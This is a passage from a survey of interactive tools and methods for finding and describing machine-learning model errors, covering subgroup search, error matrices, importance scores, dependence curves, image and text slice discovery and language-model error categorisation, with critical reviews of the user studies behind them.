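*Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws each problem group as a circle. Darker circles mark groups on which the model scores worse, and larger circles mark larger groups. In one layout, groups with similar rules sit close together on a grid. In the other, lines connect groups that share many people, and the lines are thicker where more people are shared. The user can look for a dense cluster of circles and investigate it as one problem instead of many. The user can also switch to the groups on which the model does unusually well, and look for differences between those and the problem groups.

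The thickness of a line depends on the number of shared people, which is a poor measure of similarity when groups differ in size. Two unrelated groups that each contain 30% of the people in the Census Income data would share about 9% of them by chance, or about 4,400 people. A group of 500 that lies entirely inside another group shares only 500 people with it, so its line is much thinner. Node sizes can also mislead because they follow a logarithmic scale, so a group of 14,000 does not look ten times as large as a group of 1,400.

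Visual Auditor also limits rules to two conditions to keep them readable. It would miss any failure that appears only when three conditions occur together, like the one Pastor and colleagues planted in their artificial data. Munechika and colleagues plan to support longer rules and to make the linked layout easier to read.

### The matrix of models and patient subgroups

*Error Profiling of Machine Learning Models* (Feng, Rahrooh and Bui, 2025) presents a matrix for choosing between models. It plots models against patient subgroups, and the colour of each cell is more intense the more patients in that group the model misclassified. If only one model fails on a group, another may be a better choice for those patients. If every model fails on it, the data may lack something they all need. Feng and colleagues use the matrix to compare types of model, sets of variables, sources of data and ways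 of filling in missing values. One example compares lung cancer patients' records over time with measurements from their scans.

Large groups stand out because the colour represents the number of patients, not a rate. If a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 patients in one group (5%) and 30 of 60 in another (50%), the first group's cell would be more intense, although patients in the second are ten times as likely to receive a wrong prediction. The matrix is therefore more useful for seeing how many errors each group covers than for comparing error rates.

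*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, a study of covid-19 patients, compares models more simply, by plotting the average value of each variable among the patients each model misclassified. These averages varied somewhat between models but tended to follow a similar pattern, which suggests that the models misclassified similar patients. But averages can hide a failure. If a model fails on the youngest and oldest patients, the average age of the patients it misclassifies may look ordinary.

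### Every example at once

ModelTracker shows individual cases, so the user does not need to define any groups first. Amershi and colleagues wanted developers to be able to analyse errors without interrupting their model-building to use a separate tool. They also wanted one display to replace many of the usual summary statistics and graphs, which is possible because those summaries are calculated from the individual cases. For example, if each case is a mark placed by the model's score and coloured by its true answer, the user can pick any threshold and count the false positives above it and the false negatives below it. The user can also see which errors were near the threshold and which were confident mistakes, and open any of them.

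Screen space limits how many cases a display can show individually. A high-definition screen has about 2.1 million pixels, which leaves about 42 for each person in the Census Income data, or a square six or seven pixels wide. A cluster of errors also has no description until someone opens the cases and works out what they have in common. Divisi's map also starts from single cases, but it merges them into bubbles to save space and depends on the rules in the table to describe them.

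### A session on the Census Income data

Most of these tools let users filter and re-rank the groups. Some also let users switch one condition of a rule on or off, or view the cases a number was computed from. Sivaraman and colleagues outline a Divisi session on the Census Income data that shows how these interactions can be combined.

The user loads the data, including a column that marks each prediction as right or wrong, into a notebook and clicks a button to search for subgroups. The group of married people with no capital gains or losses appears at the top of the list. In Visual Auditor, the user could filter the list with checkboxes to keep only rules that include a chosen variable, such as race.

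A group that holds 38% of the data may be too broad to act on, so the user gives more weight to the error rate, and Divisi immediately re-ranks the list. The order can change because a group's rank depends on more than one score. For example, a tool might add two scores: the group's error rate divided by the overall error rate, and its coverage.

| Group | Relative error rate | Coverage | Total, equal weights | Total, error rate counted twice |
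|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married, no capital gains or losses | 2.18 | 0.83 | 3.01 | 5.19 |
| Husbands with a vocational associate degree and no capital gains | 2.75 | 0.04 | 2.79 | 5.54 |

Counting the error rate twice moves the husbands to the top of the ranking. Which order is better depends on whether the user wants to remove as many errors as possible, which favors starting with the married group, or to find the people the model serves worst, which favors starting with the husbands.

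Next, the user clicks on a condition to switch it off and watches the error rate. Sivaraman and colleagues give an example from another dataset, of language model prompts, in which they looked for prompts where both replies were unsafe. The rate was 84% among prompts that contained both a word like "enforcement" or "personnel" and a word like "law". It fell to 80% with the "law" condition switched off, and to 52% with the "enforcement" condition switched off. The "enforcement" words therefore account for most of the pattern.

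Switching off a condition can also make it look less important than it is, because the broader group still contains the narrower one. Suppose that 90% of married people have no capital gains or losses, and that the model is wrong about 25% of them and 5% of the other married people. Switching off the capital-gains condition lowers the error rate only from 25% to 23%, although the error rates of the two groups differ by 20 points. Changing the condition to its opposite is a better check, and users can do this in Divisi through a menu of alternative values.

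The user then drags three groups onto the map: married people with some college education, married men aged 45 to 65 with no capital gains, and married women. Two-coloured borders mark the people who belong to two of the groups. If a region full of errors has no borders, the user can draw a loop around it and search for rules that describe the cases inside. Finally, the user can read the matching rows in the notebook. Individual rows can reveal mistakes in the data that an error rate would not, such as an impossible age.

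### Experiments, ratings and a survey

A clear display may still leave its users no better at finding or fixing errors. Amershi and colleagues tested this directly in a 2015 controlled experiment on debugging. Participants said they preferred ModelTracker to traditional tools, but the measured result was only that their models performed no worse with it. The researchers also tracked practitioners building real models over six months and found that they used ModelTracker often and at every stage. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a stated preference, since people rarely keep using a tool that hinders them, but it does not show that the practitioners' models improved.

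Later evaluations have relied more on opinion. Munechika and colleagues had four data scientists and engineers from Fiddler AI, which helped design Visual Auditor, use the tool to explore a dataset for an hour. On a seven-point scale, they rated it an average of 6.75 for helping them understand a model's bias, 5.75 for being easy to understand and 6.25 for helping them reduce bias. The last rating is a prediction, because nobody reduced any bias during the session. The researchers list better support for reducing bias as future work.

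Feng and colleagues' survey form, also titled *Error Profiling of Machine Learning Models*, took 20 to 30 minutes and showed figures from three medical examples. Quiz questions tested whether respondents could read the figures correctly, and other questions asked whether the figures were clear, useful for finding problem groups and likely to affect their trust in the models. Feng and colleagues conclude that clinicians, computer scientists and medical informaticians found the matrix an interpretable and intuitive way to compare errors. That conclusion describes respondents' impressions, and only the quiz could show whether they read the matrix correctly, for example whether they took an intense colour to mean a high error rate.

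### The think-aloud study of Divisi

Sivaraman and colleagues' study of 13 data scientists describes in the most detail how people use these displays. Nine had analysed subgroups before, but none had used a tool made for it. In a video session of about an hour, each received a short tutorial and talked aloud while working, with help available. They analysed an airline survey of 129,880 passengers, with 22 variables such as age, fare class and service ratings. They looked first for the kinds of passengers who were dissatisfied (57% of passengers were), and then for the kinds whose satisfaction a model predicted wrongly (4.8% of passengers). In both tasks they had to prepare findings for the airline.

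All 13 participants quickly named groups for both tasks. Dissatisfaction was common among passengers who gave neutral or poor ratings to the Wi-Fi, the gate location or online boarding. Eight participants linked the model's errors to passengers outside the loyalty programme, and seven to passengers with several neutral ratings. Three concluded that a mixture of good and bad ratings could make a passenger harder to predict. Four had expected flight delays to matter and were surprised that rules about delays seldom appeared. One of them checked by writing a rule for long delays.

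Eleven of the 13 participants ranked groups by the rate of dissatisfaction or error, and seven also used coverage. Six scanned the table for recurring variables, and six wrote their own rules to test a hunch. Nine used the map, mainly those with more experience of subgroup analysis. Six of the nine used it to discard groups that covered nearly the same passengers, and one participant cut five groups down to three that covered the same population. Another said that without the map they would have believed their groups were representative, but with it they saw that "many errors are missing". Six of the 13 found the map hard to understand at first, and five said the same of the ranking controls.

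Five participants wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or to spurious correlations. Divisi's separate evaluation set guards against chance patterns but not against spurious correlations. One participant wanted a measure of statistical significance. Four found rules about neutral ratings hard to act on and wanted to remove that value or regroup the ratings. The neutral category existed partly because the researchers had reduced five-point ratings to three levels.

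None of these counts measures how often participants were right. Pastor and colleagues planted a failure in their data and could score the answers against it, but the airline data had no known correct answers. Eight participants said Divisi would make it easier and faster to narrow down which variables to look at, but the study did not time them with and without it. Sivaraman and colleagues say they left out a comparison tool because data scientists have no commonly used alternative. Yet several participants said they usually fit a simple model that predicts the outcome and see which variables it relies on. That method could have served as the comparison, and it might also have found the Wi-Fi ratings and the loyalty programme.

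## Showing how errors vary with the predictor variables

A user who suspects that a model's errors are related to age could be asking at which ages the model is wrong most often, how much the model uses age, or how a prediction would change if the person were older or younger. Each question has its own type of chart, and users can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with 316 participants, addresses the broader problem of people drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support.

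### One variable, three answers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within a month. The model gives each patient points for age, plus 45 points if they stayed in hospital during the past year or 5 if they did not. It flags everyone who scores 50 or more. The four age bands contain equal numbers of patients, and half of each band had an earlier stay.

| Age | Points for age | Difference from the average of 20 | Increase from the band below | Error rate |
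|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | −20 | | 24% |
| 30–44 | 4 | −16 | 4 | 10% |
| 45–59 | 32 | +12 | 28 | 12% |
| 60 and over | 44 | +24 | 12 | 14% |

The model is wrong most often about patients under 30. It never flags them, because they can score at most 45, so all its errors in this group are about patients who came back. But age moves the score furthest from the average for patients aged 60 and over. Across all patients, age moves the score by 18 points on average and an earlier stay moves it by 20, so the model uses age slightly less. The score changes most with age at age 45, where it jumps by 28 points.

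Someone who looked only for the steepest change would investigate patients around 45, even though they belong to the two age bands with the fewest errors. The error rates also don't show how much the model uses age, since a model that ignored age could still do worst on young patients.

### Error rates along a variable

A chart can show how errors vary with a variable by dividing the variable into bands and giving the error rate in each. In the What-If Tool, users can sort cases into bands by any variable and colour them by whether the prediction was right. *Towards certification* (2024) describes a validation procedure for industrial models. For models that predict a number, it plots each test case's error against one variable and looks for significant patterns in the band averages. These errors can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. If half the predictions in a band are 10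 units too high and half are 10 units too low, the average error is zero. The What-If Tool can also plot the absolute error, which would average 10 units in this example.

As in a subgroup search, wide bands can hide a pattern. By default, the What-If Tool makes ten bands of equal width. In the Census Income data, about 90% of people have no capital gains, and the other values go up to about 100,000 dollars. The first band would run from 0 to 10,000 dollars and contain more than 90% of the people, so the chart could not show whether errors differ between people with no gains and people with gains of 3,000 dollars. Bands with equal numbers of people would not help much, since the zeros alone would fill nine of the ten, so the user has to give zero its own band.

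A peak in the error rate can have more than one cause. *Towards certification* suggests collecting more training data where errors are high, but also warns that some regions are harder to predict because the true answer changes steeply there.

### Importance scores

Importance scores address the second question, and SHAP is one of the most widely used methods for calculating them. SHAP takes the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the variables. The shares are Shapley values, which DivExplorer also uses. In the hospital example, a 65-year-old with an earlier stay scores 89, 44 points above the average of 45. Age accounts for 24 of those points and the earlier stay for 20. The loan experiments in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* included waterfall charts, which draw these contributions as bars that add up to the final prediction.

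To get a variable's overall importance, SHAP averages the size of its contributions over all cases, ignoring their signs. For age in the hospital example:

importance = (20 + 16 + 12 + 24) / 4 = 18

With the signs included, the contributions would cancel to zero.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's performance drops when one variable's values are shuffled among the cases. If a model relies on a variable that seemed useful in the training data only by chance, SHAP gives that variable a high score, but shuffling it doesn't reduce accuracy on new cases. Neither score shows which values of the variable the model makes errors at.

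In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues showed SHAP charts to four healthcare workers, who found them too complex and asked for simpler charts that highlight the main risk factors. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, one expert said SHAP helped in understanding the model, while two thought it might mislead people.

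### Changing one value

To answer the third question, a tool takes one case, changes one variable, keeps everything else fixed and runs the model again. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023), in *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, write the curve for a model *f* and a case *x* as

*g*(*z*) = *f*(*x* with the chosen variable set to *z*)

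The average of these curves over all cases is the partial dependence curve.

The What-If Tool draws both kinds of curve and lets users edit a case by hand. In an example from Wexler and colleagues, a neural network gives a person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336 for earning at least $50,000 a year. Raising the gains to $20,000 raises the score to 0.991. The tool can also find the most similar person who received the opposite prediction. In this example, that person is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gains, which seems to contradict the result of the edit.

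The curve for capital gains resolves the puzzle by showing that the network treats small gains as a sign of low income and large gains as a sign of high income, while zero is not necessarily a sign of either. Comparing the two similar people could not show this by itself, because they differ in three ways. The curve could still miss the dip at small gains, because by default the tool calculates it at only ten evenly spaced values. These would be about $11,000 apart if the data went up to $100,000, so users may have to set a narrower range.

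Wexler and colleagues report two cases in which the tool exposed software bugs. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that the curve for one variable was flat in every case they looked at, although they expected the variable to matter. The live model turned out not to be receiving that variable. In the other case, an engineer compared two models that predict a health measurement and found that the code preparing the data for one of them had swapped the first and last measurements. Error rates had not revealed the swap because the same code had prepared the training and test data, so the model was tested on the same unintended task it had learned and performed it accurately.

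A third case is less convincing. MIT students trained a model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk a person. For many stops, the most similar stop with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer, date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than the person's age, gender or race.

The tool's measure of similarity may have contributed to this. When two cases differ on a categorical variable, the tool adds a distance equal to the chance that two random cases share a category. With 500 equally active officers, a different officer would add only 0.002, while a different gender would add at least 0.5 if the data had two categories. The tool therefore treats stops that differ only in the officer as nearly identical. The comparison shows that a change of officer could reverse a prediction, but it is weak evidence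 that the officer mattered most.

### Curves that hide opposite effects

An average curve can be flat even though the model uses the variable in every prediction. If being older raises the score by 20 points for half the patients and lowers it by 20 for the other half, the changes cancel out. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) lists this as a weakness of partial dependence curves and uses it to manipulate them. The researcher who found the missing variable had looked at the curves for individual cases, where changes cannot cancel out across patients.

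Separate curves for groups of similar cases reduce the problem but are harder to read. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that draws such curves. Its study participants, all experienced in machine learning, quickly understood groups based on one variable, but all struggled with the display of how variables interact. Only three eventually felt they understood it.

People may do better with instructions. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people learned to pick the right curve for a case and read a variable's contribution from it. They each answered five warm-up questions, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. The questions tested whether they could read the curves of an artificial model, not whether they could tell when a model was wrong.

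### Variables that change together

Changing one variable alone can create cases that could never exist. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for the insurance industry, gives the example of height and weight. To calculate the partial dependence curve at 1.80 metres, the method sets everyone's height to that value, including people who weigh 10 kilograms. The training data include no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary, but these predictions count towards the average as much as any others.

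Averaging the predictions for real people who are about 1.80 metres tall avoids impossible cases but mixes in the effect of weight. If a model used only weight, its average prediction would still change with height, because taller people tend to be heavier. Error rates by band have the same limitation, as in the earlier example of age and self-employment.

Accumulated local effects are a compromise, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends them for correlated variables. The method divides height into narrow intervals, such as 1.75 to 1.80 metres. For the people in each interval, it calculates the average change in the prediction when height goes from the lower end to the upper end and weight stays fixed. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. The cases stay realistic because nobody's height changes by more than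 five centimetres.

Baniecki and colleagues encountered the correlation problem with a model that estimates the value of football players from data for the video game FIFA 20. The model valued Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros, and age was the only variable that lowered the estimate. When they changed Ronaldo's age and nothing else, the estimated value varied more than threefold. But a teenage Ronaldo in this calculation still has the skills of an established star, and the researchers suspected that real young players are less skilled. They therefore compared the model's average curve with the average value of real players at each age. They also checked the players' ages and found that most were younger than Ronaldo, so the model had little data to learn from at the older end of the curve.

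Even a realistic edit shows only how the model's score changes. In the hospital example, changing a patient's age from 44 to 45 adds 28 points to the score, but turning 45 doesn't make a patient much more likely to return to hospital.

### Grouping cases by their explanations

With thousands of cases, there are too many sets of importance scores to read one at a time. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) describes a notebook tool that groups cases with similar scores. The tool first compresses each case's scores into fewer dimensions, which makes the grouping faster and less sensitive to noise, and then forms the groups with a clustering algorithm. It plots the cases on a two-dimensional map and shows each group's average scores as bars. The user can redraw the groups by circling points on the map.

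Chan and colleagues describe an expert using SUBPLEX on a neural network that accepts or rejects credit applications, with data on 6,600 applicants and 37 variables. After removing a group with no high scores, the expert found five groups. In one, the model relied mainly on recent credit inquiries and seriously late payments, and in another on the age of the customer's accounts. The expert then added random variables to the data and retrained the model. The model gave these variables little weight in groups with a clear main reason, but seemed to give them more in groups without one. The expert advised caution in using the model for unusual applicants.

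That warning is useful, but cases with similar explanations can have very different error rates. In the hospital example, age takes 20 points off the score for patients under 30 and 16 points off for those aged 30 to 44, so SUBPLEX would probably group the two bands together. Yet the error rate is 24% in one band and 10% in the other. SUBPLEX users can export a group to the notebook and calculate its error rate there.

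The researchers interviewed five data scientists, who each explored the tool in a one-hour session. Some noticed high scores for variables that should have been useless and wondered whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. Most distrusted the map because positions on it have no direct meaning, but all agreed that checking every variable in every group was too much work. The researchers recorded the participants' impressions but did not score whether their conclusions were right.

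### Finding wrong predictions with several explanations

Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise errors. Their model predicts acute kidney injury in patients hospitalised with covid-19. They asked 30 people, from machine-learning students to researchers, to judge whether its predictions for 12 patients were right. They deliberately chose six of these patients because the model was wrong about them. Participants judged each prediction three times. The first time, they saw a chart of each variable's contribution. The second time, they also saw a curve for the most important variable, and the third time, they saw a SHAP chart and a second curve as well.

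| | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| Wrong | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |
| "Definitely" right or wrong | 23.1% | 35.3% |

Both correct answers and confidence rose in the study. The fall in "I don't know" answers matches more than half of the 13.6-point gain in correct answers. Among participants who gave an opinion, the share who were correct rose from about 60% to 69%. The study had no separate control group, so some of the gain could come from participants thinking about the same patient three times. Participants also answered a fixed questionnaire, so they could not choose which charts to explore.

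Errors were much more common in the test than they would be in practice. The model's overall accuracy was 89.6%, so about 104 of 1,000 ordinary predictions would be wrong. An auditor who correctly judged 66% of the right predictions and 66% of the wrong ones would catch about 69 of those errors but also reject about 305 correct predictions. Fewer than one in five rejected predictions would be wrong.

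More charts did not always help. Participants were less accurate for one patient after seeing the first curve, and for another after seeing the final charts. Of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks, 15 said that extra explanations take more analysis and risk overloading the user.

### VIME and the modified What-If Tool

In *VIME*, Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues (2024) compared two tools for models that make a series of predictions over time. One model describes how drivers behave at junctions, and the other forecasts the physical functioning of people with multiple sclerosis. VIME draws the values at each step as blocks, joined by bands that are wider for more common sequences. Users can filter the sequences, for example to cars that stop in a junction, and compare the model's output with the data.

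The 14 participants were graduate students, nearly all with practical experience of machine learning. Each examined one of the two models. They first recreated a set scenario with both VIME and a version of the What-If Tool that the researchers had extended to handle sequences, then chose one tool to explore scenarios of their own. Twelve chose VIME, and one of the other two later asked to switch to it. These choices show which tool participants preferred. The researchers also analysed what participants said and did, but did not count their errors. The What-If Tool was also at a disadvantage because it was not designed for sequences.

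The sessions did reveal real failures. One participant noticed that the driving model generated cars that slowed from over 50 miles an hour to a stop within the junction, a transition that did not appear in the data. VIME helped the participant notice this by showing the model and the data side by side.

Another participant, using the What-If Tool, saw high Shapley values for age and type of multiple sclerosis and thought the partial dependence plot contradicted them. Das Antar and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency between the tool's explanations. But a variable that raises some predictions and lowers others can have large Shapley values and a flat partial dependence curve, because the curve shows an average. A tool could avoid some of this confusion by labelling each chart with what it shows.

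### The diabetes-risk dashboard

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a dashboard that explains a model's prediction of diabetes risk. It shows a patient's measurements against those of other patients, lists the most important risk factors and recommends changes that would lower the predicted risk. Users can also edit some measurements and see how the prediction changes. In interviews about an early mock-up, six of 11 healthcare workers could not find out what would happen if a patient's blood sugar were below 6 instead of 7.5. The researchers then added icons to mark the parts users could edit.

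They tested the new version online with 45 healthcare workers and 51 people with diabetes, and graded their answers:

| Task | Healthcare workers correct | Patients correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the level and trend of a patient's risk | 91% | 76% |
| Suggest ways to reduce the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the predicted risk was high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended ranges and other patients | 73% | 65% |

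All 45 healthcare workers suggested suitable ways to reduce the risk, but 31% of them and 43% of the patients did not justify their suggestions adequately. Many of the healthcare workers who failed the comparison task had switched between patient records by hand instead of using the chart that showed all patients together.

The study also asked for ratings of understanding, usefulness and trust. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that displays of the data seem more trustworthy and useful than importance scores. The difference in trust was small among healthcare workers. Of 45, 31 said they would always trust the summary of patient data, and 29 said the same of the importance display. Among patients, the numbers were 40 and 35 of 51. Everyone used all the displays together, so the study cannot show how well either kind would work alone. It also did not compare the dashboard with another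 one.

The high scores show that people could use the dashboard, but they don't show whether people could spot the model's errors, because none of the tasks asked whether a prediction was wrong. The editing controls also have the correlation problem, since the records include both body mass index and waist circumference, and a user who lowers only one may create an unlikely patient. Unrealistic edits are a practical concern because most patients said in their comments that seeing the predicted risk change motivated them to use the dashboard.

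### Explanations without programming

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could produce these charts. They added partial dependence curves, permutation importance and SHAP to DashAI, a tool for training models without programming, and recruited ten beginners and ten experts. All 20 successfully generated and analysed the permutation importance chart, 18 the partial dependence curve and 16 the SHAP chart. Eighteen managed to compare the three.

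These success rates depend on both operating the software and interpreting its output, so they do not measure understanding alone. The questionnaires measured satisfaction and trust. Participants generally rated the explanations as useful and accurate, but experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. Abarca and colleagues say the explanations improved confidence, but every participant saw explanations, so the study has no baseline to support this. The trust questionnaire also had a reliability of 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.7.

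Half the participants received the explanations one after another and half received them together. The two groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The researchers did not ask participants to identify wrong predictions, so the study does not show which presentation better helps people find errors.

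## Finding failures in images and text, and describing them correctly

A census table comes with columns such as age and marital status, so a tool can split it into subgroups directly. Photographs and product reviews don't come with columns for traits like "taken in snow" or "sarcastic". Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives a medical example. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays often rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and miss collapsed lungs in patients without one. Those patients may not have been treated yet, so a missed diagnosis could be fatal. But many X-ray datasets don't record who has a drain, so nobody can look up the error rate for patients without one.

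Engineers often fill this gap by hand. For *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer-vision engineers. One had spent one to two hours picking out images for a single analysis. Another had studied photos in which a food detector located burgers badly. All the photos had other dishes in the background, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. The engineers seldom tested such suspicions before changing the model or asking for more data.

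With images and text, someone has to form the groups and describe what the members of each group have in common. That description is a failure hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when every error in the group is real.

### Clustering images together with their errors

Many tools start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an image or a text, so that similar items get similar lists. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, places images and phrases in the same space. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

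similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

A photo of a snowy road should score higher with the phrase "snow" than a photo of a beach does.

Domino, a method from 2022, first computes an embedding for every image. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping clusters and estimates which cluster each image came from. Domino fits this model to the true labels and the classifier's predictions as well as the embeddings, whereas ordinary clustering would use only the embeddings. The images in a cluster should therefore look alike and be wrong in the same way. Domino keeps the clusters where predictions and labels differ most, and describes each one with the phrase whose embedding is closest to it. When a standard classifier failed to recognise cars, the clusters Domino found included photos taken from inside a car and photos of racing cars.

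PlaneSpot (2023) takes its embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model being examined and adds the model's confidence as an extra number. According to Johnson and colleagues, it ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which favours large clusters with high error rates. A cluster with 20 errors among 25 images would score 16 (0.8 × 20), and one with 60 errors among 200 would score 18 (0.3 × 60).

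To measure how much such methods miss, the Stanford AI Lab researchers trained 1,235 classifiers on data altered to make each one do badly on a chosen group. Domino found 36% of these groups, and its description exactly matched the group's name in 35% of settings. Embeddings that combine images and text worked better than the classifier's own internal ones, raising the share of a cluster's top ten images that belonged to the chosen group by 15 percentage points. This result gives some reason to expect Domino to beat PlaneSpot, although the comparison did not include PlaneSpot.

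One weakness is that an embedding mixes many properties of an image, such as the object, the background and the lighting. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticizes the resulting clusters as often incoherent and hard to interpret. Newer methods reverse the order by tagging every image first and then looking for combinations of tags with many errors. The tags serve the same purpose as columns in a table. *CB-SLICE* (2026) is designed for models that first predict named concepts and then base their answer on them. It looks for failing groups and describes them using those same concepts.

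Tags can't reveal a failure that the tagger's vocabulary doesn't cover, and no method can find failures on kinds of images that the dataset lacks. For models that generate images from text, *FailureAtlas* avoids the second limit by writing new prompts to test the model instead of using a fixed dataset.

### Asking a language model what a cluster has in common

VibE replaces Domino's single phrase with a description from a language model. It clusters the images by their CLIP embeddings and lets the user rank the clusters by the tested model's average performance. Another model captions every image, and GPT-4 summarizes the captions of the images nearest the centre of each cluster, in up to 15 words for the main table. Only the captions go to GPT-4, so photos of people can stay on the company's own machines.

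VibE then gives GPT-4 the captions of 20 images from the cluster, the ten on which the model did worst and the ten on which it did best, and asks for ten concepts that are more likely to be true of the worst ten. It scores and ranks these "candidate issues" by the chance that a random image from the worst ten is more similar to the phrase than a random image from the best ten, so 0.5 means no separation. With only 20 images, the best of ten independent and irrelevant phrases would score about 0.70 on average. GPT-4 also wrote the phrases from these images' captions, which raises the scores further. A high score is a reason to look into an issue, but weak evidence that the issue causes the errors.

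The user can then type in a concept, and VibE retrieves the closest images from the whole dataset and compares the model's performance on them with its performance on other groups. Yuan and colleagues watched six engineers use the tool. One found that an object detector did worst on a cluster of 109 images, mostly of fruit in markets. A search for "fruit in market" returned 77 of the 109, and the detector did not do significantly worse on the remaining images than on the dataset as a whole. The engineer looked at the photos and found that the fault was in the labels. Some photos had a box around each banana and others had one box around the whole bunch, so adding more fruit photos with the same inconsistent labels would not have helped.

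Another engineer's conclusion was less well supported. A model that draws household objects from new angles did badly on a cluster of containers. The engineer searched for objects with holes, inspected the results and narrowed the search to plant containers with holes. This returned seven objects from the cluster, including those with the highest errors. Without these seven, the cluster was no longer significantly worse than average, so the engineer concluded that the holes explained its errors. But removing the worst members of any group improves its average, and a smaller group is also less likely to differ significantly from the overall average.

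Five of the six engineers based hypotheses on the generated summaries and issues. Some summaries were too vague to use, such as "people in various clothing". Others were accurate but incomplete. In a test of a model that reconstructs faces, the summary of the worst cluster mentioned headscarves and glasses, but most of the photos were of the same woman. Dozens of photos of one person are weak evidence of a wider pattern, so the engineer searched all 19,867 faces for headscarves and hats, and found that the model's errors were higher than average on those photos too.

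### Rules made of words

With text, a tool can use words as columns. iSEA (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022), a tool for developers of language-processing models, records whether each document contains a given word or short phrase. There are too many words to test every combination, so iSEA first trains a random forest, a collection of small decision trees, to predict the model's errors. It keeps only the words that were useful for this prediction, usually fewer than 500. It then calculates the error rate for each word and for combinations of words, and reports groups that make up at least 5% of the documents and have an above-average error rate, along with a significance test. Users can also combine words such as "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy" into a concept and test that.

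A correct rule can still suggest the wrong remedy, as an imagined session shows. A developer trains a model on government documents to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It is 80% accurate on government text but only 72% on travel writing, and "island" tops the list of words linked to errors. Only 15 training examples contain the word, which suggests adding more text about islands. But when the developer reads the errors in sentences containing "island", they have different causes. The model would have had to know that Milos is not in Africa to avoid one error, connect a botanical estate with flowers to avoid another, and connect a financial centre with banks to avoid a third. "Financial" appears more than 1,000 times in the training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the third error.

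Yuan and colleagues interviewed three engineers who tried iSEA and found that the engineers spent most of their time reading documents. Two of the engineers came to suspect that some of the ground-truth labels were wrong.

Divisi can use groups of words in the same way. Sivaraman and colleagues applied it to a dataset of about 38,000 prompts, with ratings of whether the language models' replies were safe. They clustered the words in the prompts by meaning and turned 5,000 of the clusters into columns. One column recorded whether a prompt contained a word like "phishing", "ddos" or "botnet", and another whether it contained a word like "some" or "few". With these columns, Divisi searched 75,000 rows in about six seconds.

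Sivaraman and colleagues also looked for prompts that drew one safe reply and one unsafe one. This happened with 15.9% of all prompts and 29% of those that asked for addresses. Divisi's map showed that many of the address prompts also contained "try" or "trying", and over 38% of prompts with both features drew mixed replies. The researchers suggest that the wording might affect how likely a model is to avoid doing what the user asks.

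That idea would need testing on new prompts, because the combined group is small and the researchers found it by looking for overlaps. Language models had also written the prompts to fit a fixed list of harms, so "try" may partly reflect how those models phrase requests. Columns of this kind also don't capture how words fit together, so a prompt about how to avoid phishing falls into the same group as one about how to do it.

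### Describing the mistakes of language models

Wrong answers from a language model can share a kind of mistake without sharing a topic. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) describes a method that groups wrong answers by the kind of mistake. For each one, a language model receives the context and the wrong answer, with a reference answer and correct solutions if there are any. It checks the answer step by step and summarizes the weakness in the reasoning, such as failing to recognize a certain fact. The method then sorts the summaries into named categories, with a default maximum of 25.

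Such categories can help a developer decide what to work on. They are less useful for predicting failures, because only wrong answers have a category, so no one can calculate an error rate for it. A user who learns that many errors come from overlooked facts still doesn't know which questions the model will get wrong.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that generates new questions to find a model's failures and then clusters those failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.86), which the paper interprets as a sign that they fail in more diverse ways. However, the number of clusters could also rise just because there are more failures to cluster, even if the kinds of failure stayed the same.

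Other methods have a person confirm which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* tests this approach on errors in judging whether comments are toxic. The algorithm did best when it requested labels for the errors whose group membership was most uncertain. For several groups, it then needed only 2% to 10% of the membership labels to reach competitive accuracy. People had defined those groups in advance, so the experiment shows that the method can find the members of a known kind of group with few labels, but not that it would discover a new kind.

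Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, checked whether automatic descriptions match known failures. They used exam questions labelled by subject and school mathematics problems labelled by skill. A subject or skill counted as a failure pattern if the model answered at least a third of its questions wrongly. On the school problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%.

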